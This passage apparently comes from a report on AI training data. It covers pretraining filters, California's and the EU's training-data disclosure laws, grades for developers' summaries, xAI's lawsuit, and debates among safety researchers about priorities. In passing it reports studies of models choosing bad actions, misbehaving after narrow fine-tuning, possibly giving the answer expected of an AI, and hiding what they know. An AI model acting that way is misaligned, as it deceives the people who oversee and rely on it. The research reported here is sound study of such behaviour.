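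Adding good examples still worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect survived fine-tuning. After all the models received the same fine-tuning and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples 9%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model without restarting pretraining. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points, a small drop but larger than any that O'Brien and colleagues found.

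These numbers need caution because the models only picked an answer and did not act on it. After training on millions of stories in which an AI considers a bad option and rejects it, a model may have learned which answer people expect from an AI. Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak to test whether a model would behave the same way during a long task, with tools and a reason to cheat. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples can also make a model misbehave in general, and when this was tested, the added stories didn't prevent it.

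After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI made bad choices less often than the unfiltered model, much as Li and colleagues' model trained partly on 4chan was easier to correct. Fine-tuning can also weaken a filter's effect. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that filtering unsafe pictures out of pretraining data barely reduced quality, but that later fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe output in every model.

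### Who decides what a model should not know

Methods that remove dangerous knowledge can also be used for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a government or company could use pretraining filters to remove mentions of historical events with a simple list of words, or whole viewpoints by using a language model to judge the text. Someone who altered public datasets could also influence models whose developers knew nothing about the changes. In Deep Ignorance's favour, O'Brien and colleagues published their code, their models and the share of documents each filter removed.

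The researchers did not publish the removed documents, as a precaution against misuse. Dodge and colleagues could put C4's deleted pages online, but publishing hazardous material in full would defeat the purpose of the filter. Outsiders therefore have to trust the developer or rely on an inspector who is allowed to see the removed text.

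## Training-data disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Developers seldom describe their training data in detail unless they have to, and laws in California and the European Union now try to make them do so. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and officials have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Most of the largest developers have now published summaries, but these contain few names or figures. Elon Musk's xAI is asking a court to block the California law.

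### What California asks for

AB 2013's main rule, Section 3111 of the California Civil Code, requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before offering a generative AI system, free or paid, to Californians. The rule covers systems released since the start of 2022 and applies again before each substantial modification.

California's law covers far more than the best-known chatbots. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use counts as a developer. Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) note in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that this can include companies that fine-tune an existing model. Such a company presumably has to describe only the data it used itself. Popular AI (2026) finds no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models in *Can California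 force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

AB 2013 requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" covering twelve items but doesn't define the phrase. A law firm's January 2026 alert on Mondaq found no official guidance on how much detail is enough. The law also sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

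### OpenAI's answers to the twelve items

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's public systems together in about 250 words. The table compares it with the law's twelve items.

| What the law asks for | OpenAI's answer | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the data | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data | The name of any website, dataset or partner |
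| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world | What any particular dataset is for |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | The size of the data behind any one system |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | How much there is of each, and what labels people added |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Some may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain | Whether OpenAI knows of protected works, and anything about trademarks or patents |
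| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Partners give it access to some data | Whether it paid or holds a licence |
| Whether there is personal information | There may be some, though OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | What kind of information, and about whom |
| Whether there is aggregate consumer information | There may be some | What kind |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Various techniques, to improve performance and accuracy | Which techniques, and what they removed |
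| When the data was collected | From about 2018, and still continuing | When OpenAI collected the data for each system |
| When the developer first used it | 2021 | Which system used it |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes | How much |

Only the last three answers are as definite as the questions. The answer on size is imprecise, but the law allows general ranges. On copyright, personal information and consumer information, the law requires developers to say whether the data includes them, and OpenAI answers that it may. The company almost certainly knows that its data includes copyrighted material, because copyright law protects almost anything people write online as soon as they write it. A plain yes might help someone who is suing the company. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to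 keep their data secret.

OpenAI's summary may still be legal. According to the alert on Mondaq, it touches on all twelve items, and no court has decided whether "public data" adequately describes a source. Anthropic numbered its answers and explained more, for example that it gathers public pages with a web crawler and that the data includes personal information incidentally, but it also named no datasets. Some developers used the form to promote themselves. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) answered the item about purpose by describing the company's mission to combine emotional and raw intelligence, a description that would fit any dataset.

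### The European template

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must follow a template written by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that implements the Act. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summaries should make it easier for copyright holders and people whose personal data is in the training set to enforce their rights, and should allow companies that build products on a model to judge how varied its data is. The duty also applies to open-source models. It began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027.

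The details the template requires depend on where the data came from. A provider must name the large public datasets it used but may describe licensed data in general terms, because the copyright holders already know about their own contracts. It must name its web crawlers (the programs that copy pages), state when they ran, and summarise the most relevant domain names they visited. A footnote in the notice defines these as the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

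To protect trade secrets, the Commission did not ask providers what proportion of their data comes from each source. For each kind of data, providers give only one of three size ranges. For text, these are under a billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The middle range covers both C4, with 156 billion tokens, and a dataset sixty times as large. Open Future, an organisation that had proposed its own blueprint for the template, had wanted precise figures for size and composition. It complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission weakened much of the detail.

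The AI Office can order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template properly, but not whether a particular book or photograph was in the training data.

### Separate rules for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act instead covers the faults behind the hiring and health-care failures described earlier. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Given the system's purpose, its training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and record what they assume their data measures. A developer that used the cost of care to train a system to find patients in need would have to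 record its assumption that cost reflects need, which someone might then question.

Article 10 does not require developers to publish this work, and its duties have not yet started. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the enforcement date for Article 53, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

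### Grades for the first five summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the European summaries. They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. An assessor scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by the check's importance. The weighted scores produce two percentages, one for transparency and one for usefulness, which the researchers convert into letter grades from A+ to F. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness measures whether people can find and understand it.

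A search in January 2026 found four summaries, all from small or open projects. The same study graded a similar document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
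| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying it follows the laws on personal information, and left out most of the section on user data. Bielik lost points because SpeakLeash referred readers to research papers instead of describing the datasets in the summary.

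The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form rather than how much anyone can learn about its data. The template requires little detail about licensed data, so Bria AI, which reported training only on such data, could score highly while disclosing little. The researchers also counted optional fields as compulsory, so a summary can lose points without breaking the law. One person scored each document and another checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. Having two people score separately would have better shown how much the grades depend on judgement. No one outside a company can confirm that its answers are true.

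### What the largest developers have published since

According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the EU duty to publish a training-data summary began in August 2025, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November, each with only a very brief description of its data. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) complained that the leading developers had still published none in March.

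Google and OpenAI released summaries as the date for fines approached. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The duty had existed for almost a year by then, so the prospect of enforcement probably had more effect than the duty itself.

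The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, publishes grades for training-data summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. By December 2026, the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64. The table shows one model from each of six large developers.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | Microsoft | C+ | C |
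| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

None of the six had a grade above C+ for any model. The best grades, A+ on both measures, went to the French company Pleias. The lab also found no summary for 46 models that it thought needed one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and several from Google. This count is provisional, because one summary can sometimes cover a model and others built on it.

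The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes what kept the grades low in August. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl but not which of its dated versions they had used, so nobody could look up which pages were in the data. Mistral had not named its crawler, so website owners could not block it by name. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse images, so a reader of that section can't tell whether xAI removed them.

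OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published one day before the model's European release, shows what the European template can and can't make a reluctant company disclose. It gives far more detail than OpenAI's California summary, including the name of the company's crawler, GPTBot, and the three models that produced much of its synthetic data. It also confirms that OpenAI used text from Common Crawl and conversations from ChatGPT. Because the same company answered both laws in the same year, the comparison is fairly clean, and it suggests that Europe's narrower questions work better.

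However, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, where the template asks for the most relevant domain names. The Commission's footnote calls for actual names, such as "example.com". But the notice says that providers should summarise the domains in narrative form, which gives OpenAI an argument for its answer. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of this question was unclear when the template came out. The AI Office can settle the matter by deciding whether to accept such answers, and the lab reports that it is investigating compliance.

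The European summary also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's definite answers in California, that collection of the crawled data began in 2018. The summary gives the approximate start as March 2013. OpenAI did not exist then, so the earlier date probably reflects pages that others had archived. California's law requires developers to disclose when the data was collected, whoever collected it, so 2018 may be the wrong answer.

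Both laws address an area where developers had disclosed little. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which assesses what developers disclose, found in December 2025 that training data was among the most opaque parts of AI systems. Orr, who cites the index, adds that developers were particularly secretive about how they acquired the data and about its characteristics. The European summaries now include a little information about acquisition, but they describe characteristics, such as whose language or region the data represents, in phrases like "strong English coverage".

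### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the company argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak, in violation of the Fifth and First Amendments to the US Constitution. It also argues that the law is too vague. xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. If a rival learned where xAI had found unusually good data, the rival could collect the same data without the cost of searching for it.

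On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI was not likely enough to win to deserve emergency relief. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued the point too abstractly. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he did not declare the law constitutional.

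The dispute over speech depends on how strictly a court examines the law. For most laws that compel speech, the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Courts are more lenient with laws regulating commercial speech, such as factual statements about a product. Popular AI reports that Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied the more lenient test.

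xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California answered that the company hadn't identified a single secret that the law would force it to publish, and that the information helps people compare systems and see where biases may come from. Outside groups filed arguments for the state. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), one group of researchers argued that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and illegal material. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could also bring down other disclosure laws.

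The judges appeared sceptical of xAI when they heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited the court's recent rulings on disclosure laws for drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must keep publishing summaries in the meantime.

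The climate ruling, issued nine days before the hearing, suggests where the limit might be. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, two of three judges allowed California to make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. They found that the state probably could not make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or their own predictions about climate risk. Most of AB 2013's items resemble the part that survived, because they require facts about a company's own product. The copyright item is less certain, because it requires a judgement about other people's rights in millions of works.

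The trade-secret argument is strong against a law that would require an itemised list of sources, but much weaker against the summaries that companies actually publish. xAI's own summary names broad groups such as public internet data, and a rival could learn almost nothing from it. Blankvoort and colleagues reply to the developers that small teams have produced good summaries, so rich companies can too. That answers the complaint about workload but not the one about trade secrets, because open projects like Apertus have none to protect.

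If the court upholds AB 2013 because the summaries it requires are so general, California may find it harder to demand more detail later.

### Contents, reasons and measurements

Orr doubts that even detailed lists of training data would make companies accountable. Such lists don't explain why a developer chose the data, and he argues that people can't contest a choice without knowing the reasons for it. For example, developers don't reveal how their web crawlers decide which pages to collect first, though research suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked English pages from institutions. He adds that existing documents present a messy series of decisions as an orderly plan.

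Blankvoort and colleagues criticise the template's weaknesses but consider it "for now, our best chance" to see what leading models learn from. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) regard disclosure as crucial but find that current policies often miss their own aims, partly because legislators have paid little attention to research on which kinds of disclosure work.

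The earlier cases only partly support Orr. A list of contents would not have revealed the harm done by C4's word filter or the health-care algorithm, but neither would the makers' reasons for their choices, which would have sounded sensible. Researchers found the harm in both cases by measuring how those choices affected different groups.

Disclosing a dataset's exact contents has been more useful than Orr allows. Thiel found child abuse images in LAION-5B, and Hong and colleagues counted résumés in CommonPool, because anyone could read the datasets' lists of web addresses. Such lists let outsiders check for problems the developer had not thought of. The summaries under the two laws are too vague for this, so the main case for them is that legislators can require more detail later. The Commission has said it may review the template, and the rise from four known summaries in January 2026 to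 39 in early August suggests that companies respond to rules backed by fines.

### What a harmed person can do with a summary

Suppose an illustrator thinks that OpenAI trained a model on drawings from her website. OpenAI's California summary won't help her, because it states only that the company uses public data, some of which may be under copyright. The European summary names GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler, and Common Crawl. She can search her site's visitor records for GPTBot and block it from now on, and she can look up her pages in Common Crawl's public index. If they are there, OpenAI may have used them, but she can't prove it without knowing which versions of Common Crawl the company used. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

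The copyright owner would then need to go to court. The European notice directs her to mediation or an ordinary copyright claim, and the summary could help a lawyer decide what to ask for. In California, a private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the complaint is that a disclosure page is vague. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to tell them about the use of their work, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, if greater. Wu's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that an OpenAI representative urged legislators not to impose such a duty.

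The disclosures are even less useful to someone worried about privacy, because a statement that the data may include personal information does not identify whose information it is. OpenAI's California page directs people to a form where they can opt out of having their content used for training, or ask for some personal information to be removed from ChatGPT's answers. But removing a fact from the answers does not remove it from the training data, and people who have never used ChatGPT have no content to exclude.

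Neither summary would help the people harmed in the face-recognition and health-care cases. Programs that match faces or predict costs are neither generative AI nor general-purpose models, so their makers have nothing to publish under AB 2013 or Article 53. A patient like Brenda, whom the cost-trained algorithm passed over, would depend on Article 10 if a European health service used such a system and the law classed it as high-risk. The developer would then have to check the data for that kind of bias, from December 2027 at the earliest. Regulators could obtain the records of that check on request, but Article 10 would give Brenda no right to see them.

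## Why researchers focused on existential risk rank this work low

A researcher who wanted to help patients like Brenda could spend years persuading health services to check what their software predicts. Many researchers focused on existential risk agree that this would do good, but they think most people who are free to choose their work would do more good by trying to prevent a catastrophe. They usually defend this view with a method from effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the best ways to help others with limited time and money.

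### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Scale is the amount of harm that would disappear if people solved the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to it. It matters because the first people to work on a problem usually make the cheapest improvements, so later money achieves less. Multiplying the three gives the value of an extra dollar:

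good per extra dollar = (good done / share solved) × (share solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Suppose one disease kills 10,000 people a year and gets $10 million for research, while another kills 100,000 and gets $1 billion. Doubling the budget for either would prevent 5% of its deaths. An extra $1 million would raise the smaller budget by 10% and prevent about 50 deaths a year, but it would raise the larger budget by only 0.1% and prevent about five. The extra money prevents more deaths if it goes to the disease that kills fewer people, because that disease gets so little funding.

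Existential risk scores very high on scale because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. Longtermists, who think effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, care especially about the loss of those later generations. *Longtermists Should Work on AI* argues that no other cause has such large upsides and downsides. It rejects the common advice to divide resources among several causes, arguing that work on AI would still be well ahead of the second-best cause after returns had started to fall. That conclusion depends on how much the work reduces the risk, which is the hardest part to estimate.

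### A hundred lives against eight hundred

Suppose a foundation can pay for only one of two projects. The label project would correct the training data behind a medical product, sparing 2,000 people a harm that the foundation considers one-twentieth as bad as a death. The extinction project would reduce the probability of human extinction by one in ten million.

label project: 2,000 × 1/20 = 100 lives

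extinction project: 8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 expected lives

An expected life is an average over possible outcomes. The extinction project will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a tiny chance of saving everybody. The table shows how its value changes with the estimate.

| Effect of the extinction project | Expected lives | Project with the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by one in 10 million | 800 | Extinction |
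| Cuts the risk by one in 80 million | 100 | Equal |
| Cuts the risk by one in 100 million | 80 | Label |
| 50% chance of cutting the risk by one in 10 million, 45% chance of raising it by as much | 40 | Label |

If the cut in extinction risk is ten times smaller than the foundation thought, the label project ranks higher. Nobody can observe whether the cut is one in ten million or one in 100 million, because extinction has never happened and the extinction-risk project's effect would not show up in any statistics. The label project's value is easier to check. Obermeyer and colleagues could count the illnesses of patients whom an algorithm had passed over, although they did not measure how many patients a better label helped. The figure of "a twentieth of a life" is also a judgement.

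Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to rank the extinction project below the label project. If the two cuts are equally likely, the average is 440 lives, more than four times the label project's value. A critic has to argue that the average is low, or that the project might make things worse. The last row of the table shows how much the second possibility matters. Some safety researchers take it seriously because they worry that safety work makes AI more capable.

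The calculation also depends on whom the foundation counts. If it adds 80 billion people who might live in the future, even the smaller cut is worth 880 expected lives. So two people could agree on every fact about both projects and still choose differently.

### Critch's scores for ten research areas

Andrew Critch tried to make such comparisons for AI research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), a post that defines existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity at least as morally serious as extinction. The table gives his scores out of ten, which he calls "entirely subjective".

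| Research area | What researchers try to do | Help for existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Make a system's decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
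| Human-robot interaction | Improve how people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems causing harm while they do a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Develop basic theory about agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keep systems reliable when conditions change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
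| Preference learning | Teach systems what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch's table has no row for dataset work. The closest areas are fairness, which would include a test set like the one behind *Gender Shades*, and accountability, which would include datasheets and disclosure laws. He scores both well above robustness and preference learning, which many safety researchers work on. His table is evidence that not everyone who worries about extinction dismisses this kind of work.

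A low neglect score is the main reason in Critch's table for a newcomer to avoid fairness. Critch scored its neglect at 7 in 2015 and 3 in 2020, and expected the score to fall to 2 by 2030 because so many people had become interested. Multiplying the 2020 scores for help and neglect gives 18 for fairness, 24 for agent foundations and 56 for accountability. Critch doesn't do this multiplication, and the scores are rough, so a 6 may not mean twice as much as a 3.

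A popular field can also contain neglected subjects. Critch thinks that very few people study fairness as a way to make society as a whole safer. Data work may be another example, since practitioners often see it as a chore and Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues described no study of whether documentation makes products fairer. If work is more valuable when few people do it, a first good study of that question might be worth more than another proposed documentation template.

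### How work on fairness might help prevent extinction

Critch argues that fairness research helps with existential safety by making governance demands credible. He uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society, such as "AI technology should be fair" or "AI technology should not lead to human extinction."

A company can resist a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it, and legislators are reluctant to require something that looks impossible. The company's excuse is much harder to maintain when researchers have already published a working method than when the necessary methods are ten years of research away. Critch therefore advises computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start working early on ways to meet them. He also insists that they describe their solutions truthfully, because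 exaggerated claims would make people less likely to trust evidence that a demand can be met.

Two of the cases fit the first part of this argument. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft sharply cut its errors on darker-skinned women, so no competitor could plausibly claim that a low error rate was unachievable. Small teams also completed the European Union's training-data template well before the largest companies did. But the argument also requires that meeting demands about fairness makes it easier to enforce demands about extinction, and neither case provides evidence for that.

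Critch's argument for accountability is more direct. When he wrote, a technology company could build potentially dangerous AI in private with no public rules on how to handle it, but drug companies needed permission to make synthetic viruses and had to follow externally audited safety protocols. Critch hopes that people who object to unexplained decisions by AI products will come to object to secrecy in the companies that make them. He also praises the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, because it established that governments would regulate companies' use of data, so legislators can now argue about how to improve the rules. The training-data laws in Europe and California have a similar value, since amending a weak disclosure law is usually easier than passing a new one.

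Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless. Established companies can influence a regulator to write rules that favor them over new competitors, and some rules come from people who know little about the activity they restrict. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. He still thought it valuable that technical researchers had begun to consider fairness, partly because people fight less when things are fairer.

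### Christiano's and Holtman's objections

Critch gave robustness a low score, saying that more reliable systems mostly reach the market sooner. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its designer wants, disagreed with that score.

Suppose a company will sell a delivery robot once its reliability and speed scores add up to 100. Without new research, it releases a robot that scores 60 for reliability and 40 for speed. With better methods, it could release one that scores 70 and 30. The robot might appear earlier, but pedestrians would be safer. In Critch's model, the company waits only for reliability to reach 60, so the research only makes the release earlier. Critch replied that reliability dominates decisions about real products so strongly that he treats it as the only factor.

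Neither of them had data on how companies decide when to release products. *Gender Shades* slightly supports Christiano, because companies were already selling products that often misclassified darker-skinned women. They had not waited until the products worked reliably for all groups, so later corrections improved existing products without bringing their release forward.

The larger disagreement was about alignment itself. Christiano argues that AI much more competent than people could do great harm if it pursued goals nobody wanted, so giving developers control over its goals reduces the danger directly. Critch thought that even perfectly obedient systems might leave society unstable, because they would increase everyone's power without making people better at living together. He estimated that such problems posed more risk than any single system with the wrong goals, and he wanted AI to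 be transparent and visibly fair to the rest of society as well as to its user.

Christiano answered that reforming institutions is among the most important things anyone can do, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He suspected that he and his critic disagreed mostly because they estimated the size of each risk differently, and said an argument about relative size would be most likely to change his mind. Neither of them could measure those sizes, which was also the difficulty in the foundation's choice.

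Koen Holtman, who once worked for a medical equipment company, accepted Critch's principle but drew a different conclusion from it. Medical device companies must document each step of development and testing, and a regulator can audit the records and keep a device off the market. Governments could apply the same rules to makers of powerful AI without new technical research, so Holtman ranked fairness, interpretability and accountability research lower for existential safety. He ranked problems higher if rules could not substitute for research, such as corrigibility, which means designing an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off.

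Holtman is right that many useful rules need no new algorithm. Any competent office could check whether a company has named its web crawler. But an auditor has to know what to look for. Before Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with equal scores, the health-care algorithm would probably have passed an audit of its paperwork and its accuracy in predicting cost. Such research makes a rule worth enforcing, at least where a reasonable-looking choice hides the harm.

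### The exchange between Christiano and Casper

In 2022 Christiano published a post arguing that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10% to 20% and said preventing it was his most important reason for working on alignment. He worried that companies would use alignment methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people annoyed by these products might turn against alignment research, including the part meant to keep AI from killing everyone. He still thought researchers should test their methods on existing systems.

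Stephen Casper, who later led the Deep Ignorance study with Kyle O'Brien, replied in December. He accepted Christiano's worry but objected to treating existential safety as separate from problems such as discrimination, self-driving cars and the misuse of image generators. He gave three reasons for working on these problems.

The first argument was that these harms matter in themselves. Anyone who cares about health or poverty should also care whether a medical algorithm passes over sick people.

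The second was that solving them would produce tools and laws that people could adapt for greater dangers. To deal with discriminatory AI, for example, a country must define harm in law and give victims a way to seek redress. The resulting bureaucracy might also slow the release of a catastrophic system. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes another connection, in which today's AI worsens existing dangers to humanity, and notes that existential-risk research has rarely discussed today's systems.

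Casper's third reason was political. He wrote that the safety community had a growing number of critics, many of whom worked on present-day harms and felt that safety researchers looked down on them. He thought this dismissiveness was damaging alignment's reputation more than inoffensive chatbots ever would. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post gave the opposite advice, claiming that safety researchers should keep their distance from campaigners against bias because the engineers who build AI often see those campaigners as "annoying scolds". Neither offered evidence beyond personal experience, and both may be right about different audiences.

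Christiano agreed with most of the reply. He wrote that some near-term work might even be a top priority for someone who wants to do good, but he didn't want people to misjudge his own research, which aimed to detect when a model had begun to reach its answers in an unusual way. A reviewer who thought the purpose was safer cars would find many of his technical choices strange, and another might admire the work for reasons he considered false. He also thought rules suited to catastrophic AI would differ so much from rules about discrimination that little would carry over between them.

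Casper answered that a good tool for finding hidden faults in a model should find ordinary faults too. Another commenter pointed out that a test of whether a model is hiding what it knows would not help with a self-driving car, which crashes because it can't drive well enough, not because it is hiding something.

Data curation gives some support to Casper, since Deep Ignorance took a method developers already used against abusive text and applied it to weapons knowledge. The European Union's AI Act also covers both biased hiring software and the most capable general-purpose models, so the same officials may gain experience useful for both. But Christiano's point holds for the content of the rules, because recording that cost may understate need does not help a developer learn whether a model would deceive its users.

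### Nanda's reply on priorities

Neel Nanda, another safety researcher, accepted that near-term harms matter but thought it misleading to emphasise the point. He argued that people still had to compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and that political controversy makes near-term problems harder to judge. He thought the best near-term problems to work on were faults in very widely used products that companies had little reason to fix, such as recommendation systems that do not serve their users' real interests.

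Casper largely agreed. He wrote that if the first reason were the only one, near-term work would be like many other worthy causes and probably not among the most effective. He rated it higher because of the other two. Nanda said that his main complaint was then a small one, about which reason Casper had put first.

Some dataset projects look much better than others by Nanda's test. The health-care algorithm was a strong candidate because many health systems used it, they had little reason to notice the fault, and a new label could remove most of the gap. Gender classification was a weaker candidate by 2019 because publicity had already given several companies a reason to improve. A researcher planning a year of work on present-day harm could use the test to choose between them.

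Nanda also separated two claims that readers often confuse: that effective altruists should not put their next dollar into a problem, and that the problem doesn't matter. The ranking is advice for people who are free to choose what to study or fund, such as students and foundations. It doesn't excuse a company from repairing a faulty product it sells. The maker of the health-care algorithm caused the harm and had the data needed to correct it, so it was responsible for doing so whatever the probability of extinction.

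### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some AI ethics researchers argue that this ranking does damage. Joy Buolamwini said in October 2023 that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important draws money and legislators' attention away from existing harms. Deborah Raji, her co-author on the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, said in June 2023 that the "sci-fi narrative" distracts people from tractable problems they could start on immediately. Tractability is also one of effective altruists' own criteria, and by that criterion a harm that people know how to reduce can deserve priority over a larger one that they don't know how to reduce.

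The journal *Nature* took the same side in an editorial that year, calling stories about existential risk "fearmongering", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. *Beware the Squirrel by Verity Harding* argues that AI safety and ethics compete because funds for them are limited. Harding adds that large technology companies may pay for ethics and safety teams that work on issues other than existential risk, but give them only a fraction of what product teams get. That weakens her case that AI safety and ethics are rivals, because both could grow if companies moved a little money from product development.

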